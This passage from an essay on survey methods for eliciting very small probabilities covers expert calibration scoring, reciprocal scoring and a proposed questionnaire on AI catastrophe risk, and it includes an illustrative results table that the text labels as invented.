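where n is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each range and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

| Expert | Below lowest value | Lower middle range | Upper middle range | Above highest value | Calibration score |
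|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Very overconfident | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

The method multiplies this score by a second one, which rewards narrow ranges, and uses the result as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 earlier elicitations. They weighted experts using some of the calibration questions, then predicted the answers to the others. In most cases these weights did better than equal weights.

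Doing well on calibration questions is good evidence that someone's estimates of similar quantities are reliable. An AI catastrophe doesn't resemble any question with a known answer, and participants' accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk. Someone can also give excellent ranges for the cost of computer chips and still not distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

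### Rewards for predicting other people's answers

Researchers can't yet score forecasts about 2100, so in reciprocal scoring they score predictions of other forecasters' answers instead. They randomly divide forecasters with good records into two teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast. The teams learn how well they did within days.

The method is meant to reward honesty. If the other team's members are also trying to work out the truth, a forecaster's best guess about their median should be close to their own best guess about the event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that this works if the rules prevent collusion and discourage lazy guessing. They add that, at least over short periods, people's scores for predicting one another closely match their scores for predicting events.

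But they also warn that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". The survey format can produce this kind of shared error. Suppose the members of both teams believe that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, but a percentage box leads them to give a median of 3%. A forecaster who understands this and wants the reward should predict 3%, because predicting 0.1% would lower their score even though it is what everyone believes.

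Reciprocal scoring could still help researchers study the problem. One team could answer in percentages and the other in the 1-in-X format, with each predicting the other's median. If the predictions were far off, the errors would show that even skilled forecasters don't realize how much the format matters.

### Tests that the institute announced

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute announced two tests of whether top forecasters, with good incentives, can handle tiny probabilities. One would look for contradictions between their answers. The other would ask about simulated worlds in which researchers know the right answer. A researcher could, for example, run a simulation ten million times, find that a disaster occurs in 1 run in 50,000, and see which survey format brings people's estimates closest to that figure. Success in a simulation might not carry over to questions about AI,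 but simulations would at least let researchers test accuracy near zero without waiting decades.

LEAP also includes framing tests, as Connacher Murphy mentioned in his November 2025 reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

As of December 2026, published results from these tests were hard to find, as was a working paper on low-probability judgments by Pavel Atanasov and co-authors. Some of this work may exist, but without seeing it, there is little basis for claiming that any format gives accurate answers about events as rare as 1 in a million.

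### A questionnaire for one AI catastrophe

The following design suits a survey of about 2,400 AI researchers, slightly smaller than the 2023 ESPAI. It begins with a definition:

> By the end of 2050, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period have died by its end, and these deaths would not have occurred without AI. This includes cases where people used AI as a weapon or AI systems acted on their own.

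Survey designers should run a pilot study in which a dozen researchers explain the question in their own words. The cybercrime experts asked how good the victims' defences were, how skilled the criminals were and how much time the criminals had, and some had already answered with different assumptions.

The survey then randomly assigns respondents to six groups of 400. Four groups answer in percentages, two giving the chance that the catastrophe happens and two the chance that it doesn't. One group in each pair sees the list of coins and cards. The other two groups give the chance that the catastrophe happens in the 1-in-X format, one with the list and one without. No group uses that format for the chance that it doesn't happen, because 99.9% would be about 1 in 1.001. Everyone then goes through the same steps.

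1. **Credence.** "What is the probability that this will happen?" or "The chance that this will happen is 1 in ___." The percentage box accepts at least ten decimal places. People with the other format can switch to percentages if their answer is above 50%.
2. **Meaning.** "Is this number your estimate, a way of saying that the event is likely or unlikely, or a way of saying that you don't know?" Everyone gets this question, whatever they wrote.
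3. **Confidence.** "If you studied the subject for a month, what are the lowest and highest probabilities you might end up with?" A person can be sure of a low probability or unsure of a high one.
4. **Concern.** "How worried are you about this, from 0 to 10?" This gives people a place to express alarm without raising their probability.
5. **Smaller and larger disasters.** People estimate the chance that AI kills more than 1%, more than 50% and more than 99.99% of humanity in the same way, and the chance that it kills everyone. Each probability should be no higher than the one before.
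6. **Reasons.** People write one reason why the true probability might be higher than their answer and one why it might be lower.
7. **Sense check.** The screen converts the first answer into the other format and compares it with a card or coin toss. Someone who wrote 5% reads that this is 1 in 20, a little less likely than drawing an ace. They can then keep their answer or change it.

The fifth step responds to a problem Grilo noticed in the XPT. Its questions counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, a loss of 99.99994% of the population. Grilo suspected that many forecasters were instead imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave about 800,000 people alive.

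The sense check comes last because it shows examples to people who were meant to answer without them. The main results should use everyone's first answer, with revised answers reported separately. Two weeks later, half of each group that answered about the catastrophe answers the first question again in the same format, and the other half answers it in the other format. The first half shows how much people's answers vary when the format stays the same, so any further change in the second half must come from the format or from chance.

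Researchers should publish the full distribution of answers for every group. The figures below are invented and leave out the two groups asked about the absence of a catastrophe, which would need their own columns.

| Probability of catastrophe, first answer | Percentages, no examples | Percentages, with examples | 1 in X, no examples | 1 in X, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 6% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
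| Above 0 but below 1 in a million | 1% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 in a million to just under 0.01% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 20% |
| 0.01% to just under 1% | 14% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| 1% to just under 10% | 36% | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 50% | 27% | 19% | 19% | 13% |
| 50% or more | 13% | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| **Median answer** | 5% | 2% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| **Mean answer** | 16% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| **Had no particular number in mind** | 31% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
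| **Failed the check in step 5** | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

A newspaper would report a 5% risk if it saw only the first column and a 0.2% risk if it saw only the last. The full table shows that the median depends heavily on the design, while the mean changes by a factor of only slightly more than two. In every version, at least 19% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, which neither median shows.

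With 400 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference between medians of 2% and 1.7%, but not between 5% and 0.2%. The researchers should also publish the table without the people who failed the check. If people with high or low answers fail more often, excluding them would change the result, and readers should be able to see by how much.
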